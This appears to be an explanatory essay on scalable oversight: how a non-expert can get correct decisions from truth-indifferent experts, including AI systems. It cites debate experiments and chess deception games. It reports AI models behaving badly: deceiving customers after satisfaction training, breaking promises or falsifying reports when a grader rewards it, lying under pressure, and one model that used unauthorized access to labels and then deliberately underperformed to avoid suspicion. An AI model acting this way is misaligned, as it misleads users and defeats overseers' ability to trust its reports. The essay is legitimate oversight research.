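# Getting Correct Decisions from Untrusted Experts: Why Relaxing Any One of Four Conditions Makes the Problem Easy

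## The problem and the four conditions that make it hard

An untrusted expert is a person or AI system that knows far more about a question than the person asking, and has no interest in whether the asker gets the right answer. Getting correct decisions from such experts is an old problem, and several fields study versions of it. Economists study principal–agent problems, in which someone delegates work to an agent with different interests. Computer scientists study interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. AI safety researchers usually call the problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. Here, the user is the non-expert who must make the decision, and the expert is the person or AI system the user consults.

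### Glasses or laser surgery

*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a 2019 talk by the research organisation Ought, begins with a person who wears glasses and is considering laser eye surgery. A good answer depends on medical facts, such as how risky the operation is, and on how the person weighs risk against cost and convenience. Doctors know some of this, former patients know some, and machines may one day know more than either. Ought then assumes that these experts care only about the score their answers receive. For a human expert, the score could be a fee that depends on how the user rates the work. For an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, it is the reward signal, which training adjusts the system's behaviour to increase.

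One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other recommends it because over ten years it saves more money and time than it takes. Both answers sound sensible, but the user has to reward one expert and can't tell from the answers which one deserves it. If the user rewards the more convincing answer, the experts learn to be convincing, whether or not they are correct.

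Ought contrasts this with closed tasks, where anyone can see whether the job got done. For example, anyone can count territory to see who won a game of Go, or check whether a company's revenue rose. An expert's motives matter much less in these tasks because the user can pay based on results. The user cannot do that with the surgery question, because the outcome may take years to show. The user also cannot follow the expert's full reasoning, because they lack the knowledge that they went to the expert for.

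Real doctors do care about their patients, at least somewhat. In the talk, Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller presented the expert who maximises a score "but nothing else" as a starting point, and expected that a full solution would have to assume more. Starting there is attractive because a method that works on such experts does not depend on anyone's good will.

### The four conditions

The surgery question is hard because four things are true of it at once.

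The expert is indifferent to truth, which means it says whatever earns the most reward or approval, whether true or false. This condition excludes an expert who wants the user to choose well, such as an old friend who is an eye surgeon. An indifferent expert still tells the truth when doing so earns the most reward or approval.

The user's time budget, the number of hours they can spend before the decision is due, is too short for them to study ophthalmology.

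The domain is complex, meaning the user can neither work out an answer nor check one within the time budget. The user must be unable to do either, because many answers, such as a completed sudoku, are hard to find but easy to check. Complexity also depends more on the question than on the subject. Ought's example of an easy question about eye surgery is which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. The user can read the posts and see which of two summaries fits them better.

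Because this definition includes the time budget, the two conditions are not fully independent. Most fields would stop being complex in this sense if the user had ten years. Lifting the time limit therefore has to mean that the subject stays as intricate as it was and the user has enough time to work through it.

The accuracy bar, the share of decisions that must be correct for a method to count as reliable, is high. It only matters if it is above the user's solo accuracy, the share the user gets right without any expert. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gave a reason for wanting a high bar. If a language model proposes drug candidates for a new disease and nobody knows whether to believe it, the proposal is close to useless. Bowman was content to leave many questions unresolved, provided the resolved ones were correct. The person with the glasses can't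 leave the question unresolved, since putting off the operation is also a decision.

### Indifference, hostility and error

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from indifference to truth in *On Bullshit*, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter, Frankfurt's term for the indifferent speaker, doesn't care what is true.

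If a question has a yes-or-no answer, an expert who is reliably wrong is as useful as an honest one, because the user can do the opposite of what the expert advises, at least until the expert starts to expect it. A user can also follow a sincere expert who is sometimes mistaken and accept the occasional error. But an expert who is indifferent to the truth gives whatever advice pays best. When pay is unrelated to the truth, neither following that advice nor reversing it helps the user.

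Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's distinction into a measurement. For each of many statements they record *p*, the probability a language model internally assigns to the statement being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. A sincere model has r near +1 and a systematic liar has r near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores close to 1. Honest mistakes leave the index low, since a mistaken model still asserts what it believes.

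They also ran an experiment in a simulated shop, where a customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price, while the AI assistant may have information about the product's features. The assistant was Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta. Before training for customer satisfaction, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of the cases where it was absent, and in 20.9% of the cases where the assistant had no information either way. After the training, those figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. When the product had the feature, the trained assistant said so 97.8% of the time. It therefore usually claimed the feature was present whether or not it was, though the gap between 97.8% and 67.9% means that its claims still carried some information. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model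 about what the truth was.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in a newer model than Llama-3-8b, OpenAI's o3, using versions saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. One copy's documents said the grader rewards task completion, and the other's said it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a coding job that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the completion documents and 9% of the time after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

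The late version's honesty depended on the reward, whereas a hostile model would have broken the promise in both cases and an honest model would have kept it in both. The late version therefore comes very close to the definition of a truth-indifferent expert. Because these models were unfinished, the finding is evidence about what training for results can produce, but much weaker evidence about how released products behave.

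Theoretical computer scientists had formalised this kind of expert earlier. In 2012 Azar and Micali, in *Rational proofs*, replaced the "good" and "malicious" provers of the classical theory with merely rational ones. The verifier has a budget *c* and pays a reward between 0 and *c* that depends on the transcript of the conversation, and the prover maximises the expected reward. Such a prover "may lie, but only to increase his payment", in the words of *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015). In these protocols the reward reaches its maximum only if the verifier learns the correct answer, so the prover's self-interest leads it to help the verifier learn that answer. The person choosing between glasses and surgery would want such a payment rule but doesn't know how to write one.

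Experimenters often use hostile experts anyway. In Ought's trials, one participant tried to answer accurately and another tried to trick the user (called the judge in these experiments) into picking the wrong answer. This serves as a stress test, because an indifferent expert will sometimes be rewarded more for the false answer and will then argue for it as hard as a deceiver would. Listening to one expert who argues for an assigned answer may not help the judge at all. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 51.25% of the time before hearing such an expert and 48.75% afterwards.

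### How experiments build the conditions in

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on two of the conditions. According to *Writeup*, their account of the project, they wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the arguments and decide. Their procedure was debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and used concepts that the judges found unfamiliar and confusing. For example, when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same?

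The team required questions that smart, attentive judges would often get wrong but debaters could reliably get right. There could be no single decisive argument for the correct answer. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was correct. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation. Together, these requirements serve as a working definition of a complex domain. To illustrate indifference, Barnes and colleagues describe a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. They expect the physicist to give lazy and incorrect answers, and they expect the same problem with an AI system that has superhuman knowledge of physics and is rewarded based on human ratings.

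The team chose 90% because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, after informal debates had proved unreliable even with very capable judges who spent about an hour. Testing against a bar that high is also quicker than testing for a small statistical improvement over a baseline.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran into the time condition from the other side. Their experts had read a short story, the judge had not, and the question was about the story. The experts could quote short passages, so in a long enough debate they would end up revealing the whole story and there would be no expertise gap left to study. The researchers therefore charged the judge for time. A judge who asks for *t* further rounds and ends up giving probability *p* to the correct answer scores

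log₂(p) − 0.05t

Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure and expects more argument to leave them 90% sure of one answer or the other. The expected gain is about 0.25, enough to justify at most five more rounds. To ensure complexity, Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, and that every reader with unlimited time got right.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave participants five minutes with stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, plus a capable but unreliable AI assistant. They also left out one participant who wasn't facing the problem, having scored 89% on the stories unaided when the others scored 49%.

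*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) formalizes a problem with most of the same parts. An AI prover with unlimited computing power faces a human verifier who has a limited number of rounds and must judge arguments they could not have produced. The accuracy bar is a chosen error level δ, the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a false claim. The guarantee holds whatever strategy the prover uses, so it covers both indifferent and hostile experts. But it requires a supply of checks that the human can carry out and that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, and complex domains lack such checks.

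None of these works covers the four conditions as a set and what each contributes. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) comes closer, with a short list that answers the objection that people hand over intellectual work all the time. It argues that these people usually could have done the work themselves, only needed to keep up appearances, or were buying something so standardised that it took little fresh thought. If people could do the work themselves, the domain isn't complex for them, and keeping up appearances sets a very low accuracy bar. Standardisation has no obvious counterpart among the four conditions.

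### Dropping one condition at a time

We can test what a condition contributes by relaxing it, which means dropping it, keeping the other three, and looking for a simple method that now lets the user meet the bar. (Bowman and colleagues use "relaxations" differently, to mean simplifications of their experimental design.) If a simple method works, the difficulty of the hard case, in which all four conditions hold, depended on the dropped condition. Finding such a method for each of the four conditions would show that no three are enough to make the problem hard. The hard case might still be solvable by a cleverer procedure, perhaps a form of debate.

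Suppose the decision is yes or no, with each answer equally likely to be right. The user alone gets 60% of such decisions right, the expert knows the correct answer 97% of the time, and the accuracy bar is 90%. The user has one hour. The expert earns a fee whenever the user follows the advice, whether or not it is correct. The 90% bar is close to the OpenAI team's, and the other figures are invented.

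| Condition | In the example | Without it, the user can |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-indifferent expert | The fee depends only on the user following the advice | Ask |
| Short time budget | One hour | Learn the field |
| Complex domain | An hour is too little to find or check the answer | Check |
| High accuracy bar | 90%, against a solo accuracy of 60% | Decide alone |

Over a hundred decisions, the user alone makes 40 mistakes, and the bar allows 10. The expert would make only 3 from ignorance, so the expert knows more than enough to meet the bar. The problem is that the expert is paid when the user agrees, whether the advice is yes or no, unlike a clinic that earns money only when it operates. If the user already leans toward one answer and is more willing to follow advice that matches it, the expert does best by working out which answer the user favors and recommending it. The user then follows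 the advice and is still right only 60% of the time.

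## If the expert is truthful, the user can ask

Suppose the expert in the running example no longer earns a fee for agreement and wants the user to choose well, while the other three conditions stay in place. The user can then ask which option is better and take it. This makes the user right as often as the expert, 97% of the time, which is above the 90% threshold. The conversation may last five minutes, and the user may finish it knowing no more about the subject than before.

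The person with the glasses could settle the matter by calling the old friend who is an eye surgeon. People handle most questions outside their own field this way, so they can easily overlook how much the friend does besides not lying.

### What a truthful expert has to do besides not lying

The expert also has to be competent. If an expert sincerely reports beliefs that are right 85% of the time, a user who follows them will be right 85% of the time, which is below the required accuracy.

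The user also has to understand the answer. Suppose the user misunderstands a share *m* of the answers and decides those cases no better than a coin toss would. Accuracy is then 0.97(1 − m) + 0.5m, which is at least 90% if *m* is no more than about 15%. Users should misunderstand a plain yes or no less often than that, but advice such as "have the operation unless your corneas are thin, but wait if your prescription is still changing" is easier to misunderstand.

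A harder requirement is that the expert volunteers what matters. The user doesn't know which facts bear on the decision, so can't ask for them, and an expert can mislead such a user with only true statements. The US Food and Drug Administration worked with the National Eye Institute and the Department of Defense to study how patients fare after LASIK, a common laser eye surgery. ScienceBlog's *many patients report new visual symptoms following lasik surgery* reports that in the first of two studies, 55% of participants had normal scores for dry-eye symptoms before surgery, and 66% did three months after it. A surgeon can therefore truthfully tell a patient that dry-eye symptoms are less common after the operation than before it.

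But across both studies, about 28% of the participants who started with normal scores had symptoms at three months. If that share held in the first study alone, roughly 26 of every hundred patients lost their symptoms and 15 developed them. A patient whose eyes feel fine has no symptoms to lose, so 28% is the relevant figure for them, even if some of those people would have developed symptoms without surgery. A patient who hears only about the overall improvement will be misled.

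The same research also led to opposite headlines. The press release *Long-Awaited FDA Report on LASIK Confirms Safety and Effectiveness* (2014) quoted the president of a surgeons' group, who expected the findings to reassure hesitant patients. The European eye surgeons' society ESCRS published *FDA releases LASIK patient survey, warns of large numbers of dissatisfied patients*. Between 1% and 4% of participants were dissatisfied with their vision, a small share that still amounts to many people when millions have had the operation.

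Omissions like this are common enough in the field to have drawn the FDA's attention. In 2009 the agency wrote to eye-care professionals about how they advertised the lasers. It then received more complaints that they were not telling consumers about the procedure's limitations and risks, and in 2011 it wrote again to remind them that the law requires them to give balanced information.

A clinic that sells operations has a motive for leaving things out, but Davies (2022) showed in *Why do experts give simple advice?* that an expert without that motive may do it too. In Davies's model, the expert wants the user to take an action only if it is good, and can say either "do it" or "do it if a condition holds". The condition predicts the outcome only if the expert is competent. Conditional advice is better on average, but it lets the user find out afterwards whether the expert was competent.

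In one of Davies's examples, an expert has a one-in-four chance of being competent, and conditional advice raises the user's accuracy from 50% to 60%. The expert's reputation loses more from a failure than it gains from a success, so the expert keeps quiet about the condition if they value a perfect reputation more than about three times as much as a correct decision by the user. This expert never lies and cares about the user, but is still not truthful enough for asking to work.

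### How sure the user has to be

Even an expert who meets all these requirements is of limited use to someone who can't tell them apart from an indifferent one. Let *t* be the probability that the expert is truthful, and suppose that an untruthful expert is right half the time. A user who always follows the advice has an accuracy of

0.97t + 0.5(1 − t)

To reach 90%, *t* must be at least 0.40/0.47, or about 0.85. The threshold depends on what the untruthful experts do.

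| An untruthful expert | Is right | *t* needed to reach 90% | *t* above which following beats deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives advice unrelated to the truth | 50% | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Recommends what the user already favors | 60% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Recommends what they believe is wrong | 3% | 0.93 | 0.61 |

If untruthful experts give advice unrelated to the truth, a user does better by asking than by deciding alone even when only one expert in four is truthful. Reaching the bar requires a much larger share. That share, *t*, has to be the real proportion of truthful experts among those the user follows, so feeling 85% sure doesn't help a user who is overconfident.

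*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying this recognition problem with machines. A chess player receives advice from an oracle, a program that plays far better than the player. A random draw decides whether the oracle's goal is for the player to win or to lose. The player knows the odds but not the result, and the odds are bad enough that always ignoring the oracle is better than always obeying it. In the bottom row of the table, that would mean a *t* below 0.61.

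They suggested training the player and both kinds of oracle by the self-play method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, against an opponent that had learned without oracles. They most wanted to know how low the probability of a friendly oracle could fall before the trained player stopped listening. A threshold of 20% would be better news than one of 40%, because a player that benefits from such unreliable advice must be able to tell some of the good advice from the bad.

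There are exceptions, which they planned to screen out. If a prize is behind one of N doors and the player has no idea which, following the oracle beats guessing whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. A player in a nearly lost position also has little to lose by following its advice.

Miller and colleagues pointed out that a deceptive oracle can say anything a friendly one can, so an oracle's claim to be friendly doesn't prove that it is. This uncertainty also makes a friendly oracle less useful. The strongest move can look bizarre to a human, so a friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that looks better to keep the player from ignoring its advice.

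### Recognizing the honest adviser at chess

In 2023, volunteers on the forum LessWrong tried a version of this with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game. The player, Alex, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale and faced a computer opponent that the organizer estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers, at roughly 1500 to 1600, discussed the moves with Alex in a text chat for two and a half hours. The organizer was one of the advisers and gave honest advice. The other two wanted Alex to lose, and Alex did not know which adviser was honest.

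Alex won. But when the game was over Alex put 70% on one of the deceivers, aphyer, being the honest adviser.

That mistake is less foolish than it sounds, because both deceivers spent the first half of the game recommending mostly good moves to build trust, and the opponent's game collapsed before aphyer could exploit that trust much. At move 21 the honest adviser supported an aggressive queen move. Aphyer pretended to worry that the queen would get trapped, and Alex played something quieter. A chess engine later showed that Black really could have trapped the queen, so aphyer had accidentally kept Alex from following the honest adviser into a blunder. Nine moves later the honest adviser proposed a pawn sacrifice to reach an endgame they thought was winning. Everyone else found it suspicious, and Alex played another move.

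So Alex's win is poor evidence that a user can succeed by finding the truthful expert and asking them. Alex reported judging the moves rather than the advisers, avoiding risky positions, and treating agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. This was a form of checking, and the organizer doubted that it would work with a larger gap in skill. The organizer also wondered afterwards whether holding back suspicious-looking moves would have been better, the adjustment Miller and colleagues had expected a friendly oracle to make.

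*AI debate*, a challenge that another chess player posted soon afterwards, tested recognition more directly. Its author played two "AI" advisers, one honest and one deceptive, who recommended different moves in a fixed position, and readers could question both. One reader, with a self-estimated Chess.com rating of about 1450, cross-examined them over several rounds and decided with 75% confidence to trust the deceptive one. An engine put White about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move and about two pawns behind after the move the reader chose. The reader had set traps for both advisers but never asked about the line that refuted the bad move.

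In an earlier position, the same reader had at first agreed with the honest adviser. The adviser then supported the recommendation with a line of analysis too long for the reader to follow. This made the adviser seem deceptive, and the reader switched sides. The author admitted that the two moves were close in strength and that the explanations could have been better. Still, a truthful expert can seem dishonest when the user can't understand the explanation.

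Two people picking the wrong adviser is too small a sample to establish an error rate. But even if they had been right to be 70% and 75% confident, the running example requires 93% confidence when the alternative is a deceiver.

The second game in the Deception Chess series had a much wider skill gap, between a player new to chess and advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The player lost. At least once, and perhaps twice, confusion over chess notation led the player to make a different move from the one the advisers meant. The decisive mistake came at move 22, when the player was running out of time. One deceiver suggested capturing a rook, and the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The player captured it immediately and lost the queen. Afterwards the player was sure that this deceiver had been lying. If the player already thought so at move 22, recognizing the liar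 wasn't enough to prevent the blunder.

People disagreed about what the game showed. The organizer treated the trouble with notation and the short clock as confounders. One commenter objected that they were part of what the experiment was meant to measure. People who take advice from AI systems will also make basic errors and run short of time, the commenter argued, and a good expert should prevent those errors. If the liars' presence kept the honest adviser from pausing the game to explain notation, that would be worth knowing too. Another commenter replied that someone who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, so the game showed little about deception.

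The objection is right about whether asking works. In the running example, misunderstood answers and answers from untruthful experts must together fit within a margin of about 15%. Whether the liars caused the loss is a separate question, and answering it would require a comparison game with the same player and three honest advisers.

### Making experts truthful with penalties

A user doesn't have to judge an expert's character if everyone knows that the expert would lose more by lying than they would gain. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) tested this in *Competition in the Courtroom* with students answering two-choice problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test. The students had 60 seconds per problem, earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

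For each problem, the experimenter picked two other students as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned money for every student who answered correctly and the other for every student who answered wrongly. Everyone knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert was which. Each expert then announced "a" or "b".

In some rounds both experts faced a fine for lying. In others the experimenter checked their statements, either every time or depending on a die roll, and silently replaced false ones with the right answer. In another variation, the experts exchanged reasons in writing before the students decided. The table shows estimated earnings per problem for students with math scores below the group's median, and for all students on hard problems, defined as those that fewer than half of the students working alone got right.

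| Condition | Students with lower math scores | All students, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| Two competing experts | $0.07 | $0.13 |
| With a $15 fine for lying | $0.35 | $0.40 |
| With a $1 fine for lying | $0.28 | $0.36 |
| With a 50% chance of a check | $0.32 | −$0.09 |
| With a free exchange of reasons | $0.27 | $0.12 |

If students left nothing blank, earnings of 9 cents correspond to 59% correct, almost the solo accuracy in the running example, and earnings of 35 cents correspond to 85%. The conversion is rough because the earnings are regression estimates, and a few estimates for easy problems exceed the 50-cent maximum.

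Competition alone did not help the weaker students. The $15 fine helped a great deal, as it should have, because with the usual 11 students answering, an expert could gain only $5.50 by lying. Boudreau and McCubbins also quizzed the students beforehand to make sure they understood the experts' incentives, so these students knew that their experts had the answer and good reason to give it. If the conversion is about right, the students still fell short of 90%, perhaps because some of them trusted their own work over the experts' advice.

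More surprisingly, the $1 fine worked nearly as well, even though an expert who fooled the whole group would still have come out ahead.

The results are less consistent for hard problems, which are the most like a complex domain. With a 50% chance of a check, students did worse on these problems than students working alone. Adding a $1 fine for experts caught lying raised earnings to $0.43, but with a $2 fine they were only $0.14. There is no obvious reason for a larger fine to make advice worse, so some of this variation is probably noise. Hearing experts exchange reasons helped students with hard problems no more than hearing only their answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suspected that the reasons were too hard to follow or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying.

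The fines and checks also depended on an experimenter who knew the correct answers. In the hard case, nobody knows the correct answer when the decision is due. Paying experts by results and auditing a random sample of their answers are ways to manage without that knowledge.

### How close AI systems come

Like the index of Liang and colleagues, a benchmark called MASK compares what a model asserts with what it believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as a set of more than 1,500 examples that first elicit a model's belief and then pressure the model to contradict it. In one type of example, the model's instructions contain certain facts but encourage it to tell the user something else.

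*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study that used MASK. About 83% of models yielded to the pressure, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more honest.

These figures come from conversations designed to get models to lie. A user who asks a plain question can expect a more truthful answer. But a customer using a company's chatbot usually can't see the instructions the company has given it.

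*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models as advisers in a standard economic game that gave them a reason to mislead. The adviser knows a number, a listener has to act on it, and the adviser would prefer the listener to act on a somewhat different number. Theory predicts that the adviser will name only a range. Instead, the models stated the true number plus their bias. If the true number is 40 and the bias is 5, for example, the adviser says 45. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and get the exact answer, while one who takes the advice at face value is off by 5.

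The models that reason before answering could play the vague strategy. When told how many ranges to use, the strongest one named the theoretically correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages. But in 29 of 32 comparisons, the adviser did worse with this strategy than with its usual candor, once the listener had adjusted. So the models were candid where candor served them better, as an expert indifferent to the truth would be. The study does not show what they would do if vagueness served them better.

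Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, set out to tell these two kinds of candor apart. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the two agree, so the researchers made them disagree. The invented documents in the promise-breaking experiment also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewards. Their measure is the difference between how often the two copies of a model show the same behavior:

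gap = (rate when the grader favors the behavior) − (rate when the leadership favors it)

In the broken-promises test, the gap was 16 points for the early version of o3 and 78 points for the late one. The gap also grew in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports. The researchers also set other authorities, such as users and the leadership, against each other on questions of coding style. Those gaps stayed comparatively flat over training while the grader's grew, so o3 had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

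Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test and respond to the test. Anthropic similarly warns that a model may behave differently in its audits if it realizes it is being evaluated. They also cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A user who estimates *t* from a system's track record has to allow for behavior like this.

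Training on more examples of honest answers may not remove the problem. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains why, drawing on the Alignment Research Center's work on getting AI systems to report what they know. Suppose trainers reward a system for answers they believe are true and penalize it for the rest. A "direct translator", which reports what it knows, would do well. So would a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe and says that. The two score the same if the trainers never make a mistake, but if they sometimes do, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistakes.

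The human simulator correctly answers questions that people can answer correctly. In the running example, though, it would predict what the user would conclude alone and give that as its answer, so the user would be right 60% of the time. Its developer might have tested it on thousands of questions with known answers and found it truthful on 95% of them. A user who took this figure as *t* would expect to clear the 90% bar easily, but would make 40 mistakes in a hundred decisions.

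## If time is unlimited, the user can learn the field

Suppose the expert again earns the fee for agreement, but the user has unlimited time to decide instead of an hour. The subject is just as intricate, and the required accuracy is still 90%. The user can then ignore the expert, read the textbooks, and work through past cases until they can answer such questions unaided.

Once the user has learned the field, the expert's motives don't matter. The expert still recommends whatever the user favors, but the user now favors the right answer at least nine times out of ten. So the expert's advice is right just as often, and the user gains nothing from it.

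For the person with the glasses, this would essentially mean training as an eye doctor to decide about one operation. Few people would do that, but it would work even if every eye surgeon earned a fee for recommending the operation.

### How long learning takes

Suppose that after *h* hours of study the user's accuracy is

0.60 + 0.37(1 − e^(−h/500))

The curve is invented, like most figures in the running example. It starts at the user's solo accuracy of 60% and climbs toward the expert's 97%, closing about 63% of the remaining gap every 500 hours.

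| Hours of study | Accuracy | Mistakes in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40 |
| 1 | 60.1% | 40 |
| 100 | 66.7% | 33 |
| 500 | 83.4% | 17 |
| 830 | 90.0% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 96.3% | 4 |

The user reaches the bar after about 830 hours, or 21 weeks at 40 hours a week. Even the first hour, the most productive on this curve, adds less than one correct decision in a thousand. Real beginners may do worse, since they can spend many hours on vocabulary before they answer one more question correctly.

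Learning a field takes much less time per decision for someone who has to make many decisions in it. An official who studies for 830 hours and then rules on a thousand similar cases spends less than an hour of study on each, while the person with the glasses spends all 830 hours on one decision.

The user also needs a way to tell when they have studied enough. Practice questions with known answers would work if they resemble the real decision. Without them, a user might stop at 500 hours, feeling like an expert but still being wrong 17 times in 100.

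Some experts' fields would take far longer to learn. Ought planned to eventually run experiments with experts fluent in concepts that judges could not learn "in a meaningful amount of time".

### What extra time buys

Reading comprehension is a convenient way to measure the value of time, because researchers can hurry some readers and let others finish the text. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this in *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. Michael and colleagues later used this set in their debates.

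The hurried readers first saw a question and its four answer choices. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer after the text disappeared. Five people tried each question this way, and a majority answered wrong on 49.9% of the questions. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer and averaged $1.03 per ten questions, so on average they got about half right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

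For a sample of 367 questions, Pang and colleagues had three other people read the whole text without a time limit. Their majority answer was correct 93.5% of the time. On the questions that most hurried readers had missed, it was correct 89.1% of the time, just below the threshold in the running example.

A single reader would probably score a little lower, since a vote among three people tends to be more accurate than one person's answer. On the other hand, some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of an earlier group of unhurried readers, and more than a quarter of the questions the researchers analyzed by type asked for some interpretation.

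A judge in a long enough debate gets the same benefit, because the debaters' quotations eventually cover the whole story. As Bowman pointed out, the judge can then read the story and ignore the arguments, so the debaters' motives no longer matter as long as the quotations are genuine.

But a short story is unusually easy to learn, because everything the reader needs is in the text and the only skill required is reading. Earlier in the process, people took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer all 20 of its questions, so an hour was effectively unlimited time for this task.

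GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a benchmark built mainly by David Rein at New York University, comes closer to a real field. According to Bowman, who collaborated on it, people with PhD-level training in a branch of biology, chemistry or physics wrote difficult multiple-choice questions that other specialists in the same branch could answer. Question writers from other fields, such as a physicist given a chemistry question, did poorly even after searching the web and skimming papers for 30 or 45 minutes.

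These outsiders were trained scientists who knew how to look things up, so a lack of general ability can't explain the result. Many of the questions depended on knowledge that specialists pick up through practice. In Bowman's example, an intermediate product is bright yellow, a detail that many papers about the compound might leave out.

Half an hour is far from unlimited time, so GPQA doesn't show how the physicist would do after 830 hours of chemistry. The best evidence is that specialists could answer the questions after years in their field. But people who finish a doctorate in chemistry are not a random sample, and others might stop improving well before that level.

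### Learning that levels off below the bar

The learning curve above assumed that the user could eventually match the expert. If the user's accuracy levels off at 85% instead, the formula becomes

0.60 + 0.25(1 − e^(−h/500))

This user is at 84.5% after 2,000 hours and 85.0% after 10,000. They never reach 90%, so unlimited time is not enough for them.

A ceiling only slightly above the bar also causes trouble. If accuracy levels off at *c*, the user needs

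500 × ln((c − 0.60)/(c − 0.90))

hours to reach 90%. That is about 830 hours when *c* is 97%, 1,390 when it is 92% and 1,720 when it is 91%. The number grows without limit as *c* approaches 90%.

The ceiling can be low because some decisions depend on facts that only the expert has observed. For example, the surgeon has measured this patient's corneas, and no textbook contains the result. If a quarter of the user's decisions depend on such facts and the user can only guess at them, a user who has learned everything else is right about 85% of the time. The user can reach 90% only if such decisions make up no more than about 15% of the total, which was also the limit for misunderstood answers when the user relied on asking.

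The QuALITY results also depend on this kind of access. A judge who never sees the story would not learn what happens in it by studying literature, even for a decade.

A user with unlimited time can sometimes repeat the observation, for instance by having another clinic measure the corneas. That is impossible if the event is over, and impractical for some observations that other people could in principle repeat. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes an extreme case, an experiment measuring the lifetime of charm particles that took 99 physicists and about 280 person-years of work. A user would not live long enough to repeat the experiment alone.

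### Skill that the textbooks leave out

Even a user with a complete library may lack something that practitioners know. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970. Collins wrote in *The TEA Set* (1974) that anyone who had already built one could make the simpler version in a few days.

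Physicists who had only written articles to work from built devices that looked right but never produced laser light, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The wire from a large, heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which slows changes in the current. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. People with only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

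Collins concluded from cases like this that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on rules that may be impossible to put into words. Even someone solving an equation has to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, and no list of such rules would be complete.

The laser isn't strong enough evidence for that conclusion, because the missing advice, "keep the wire short," is easy to write down once somebody realizes that it matters. The sapphire case seems similar. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reported that Western scientists had only just repeated twenty-year-old Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly a vibration in the material dies away. They took two decades partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, but they did succeed.

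Unlike the person with the glasses, the laser builders could switch the device on and see at once that they had missed something. A user who has read everything about eye surgery but lacks a surgeon's feel for borderline cases may not notice the gap. The usual remedy is to work alongside people who have the skill, but they may be the same experts the user didn't trust.

### Limits on what a person can grasp

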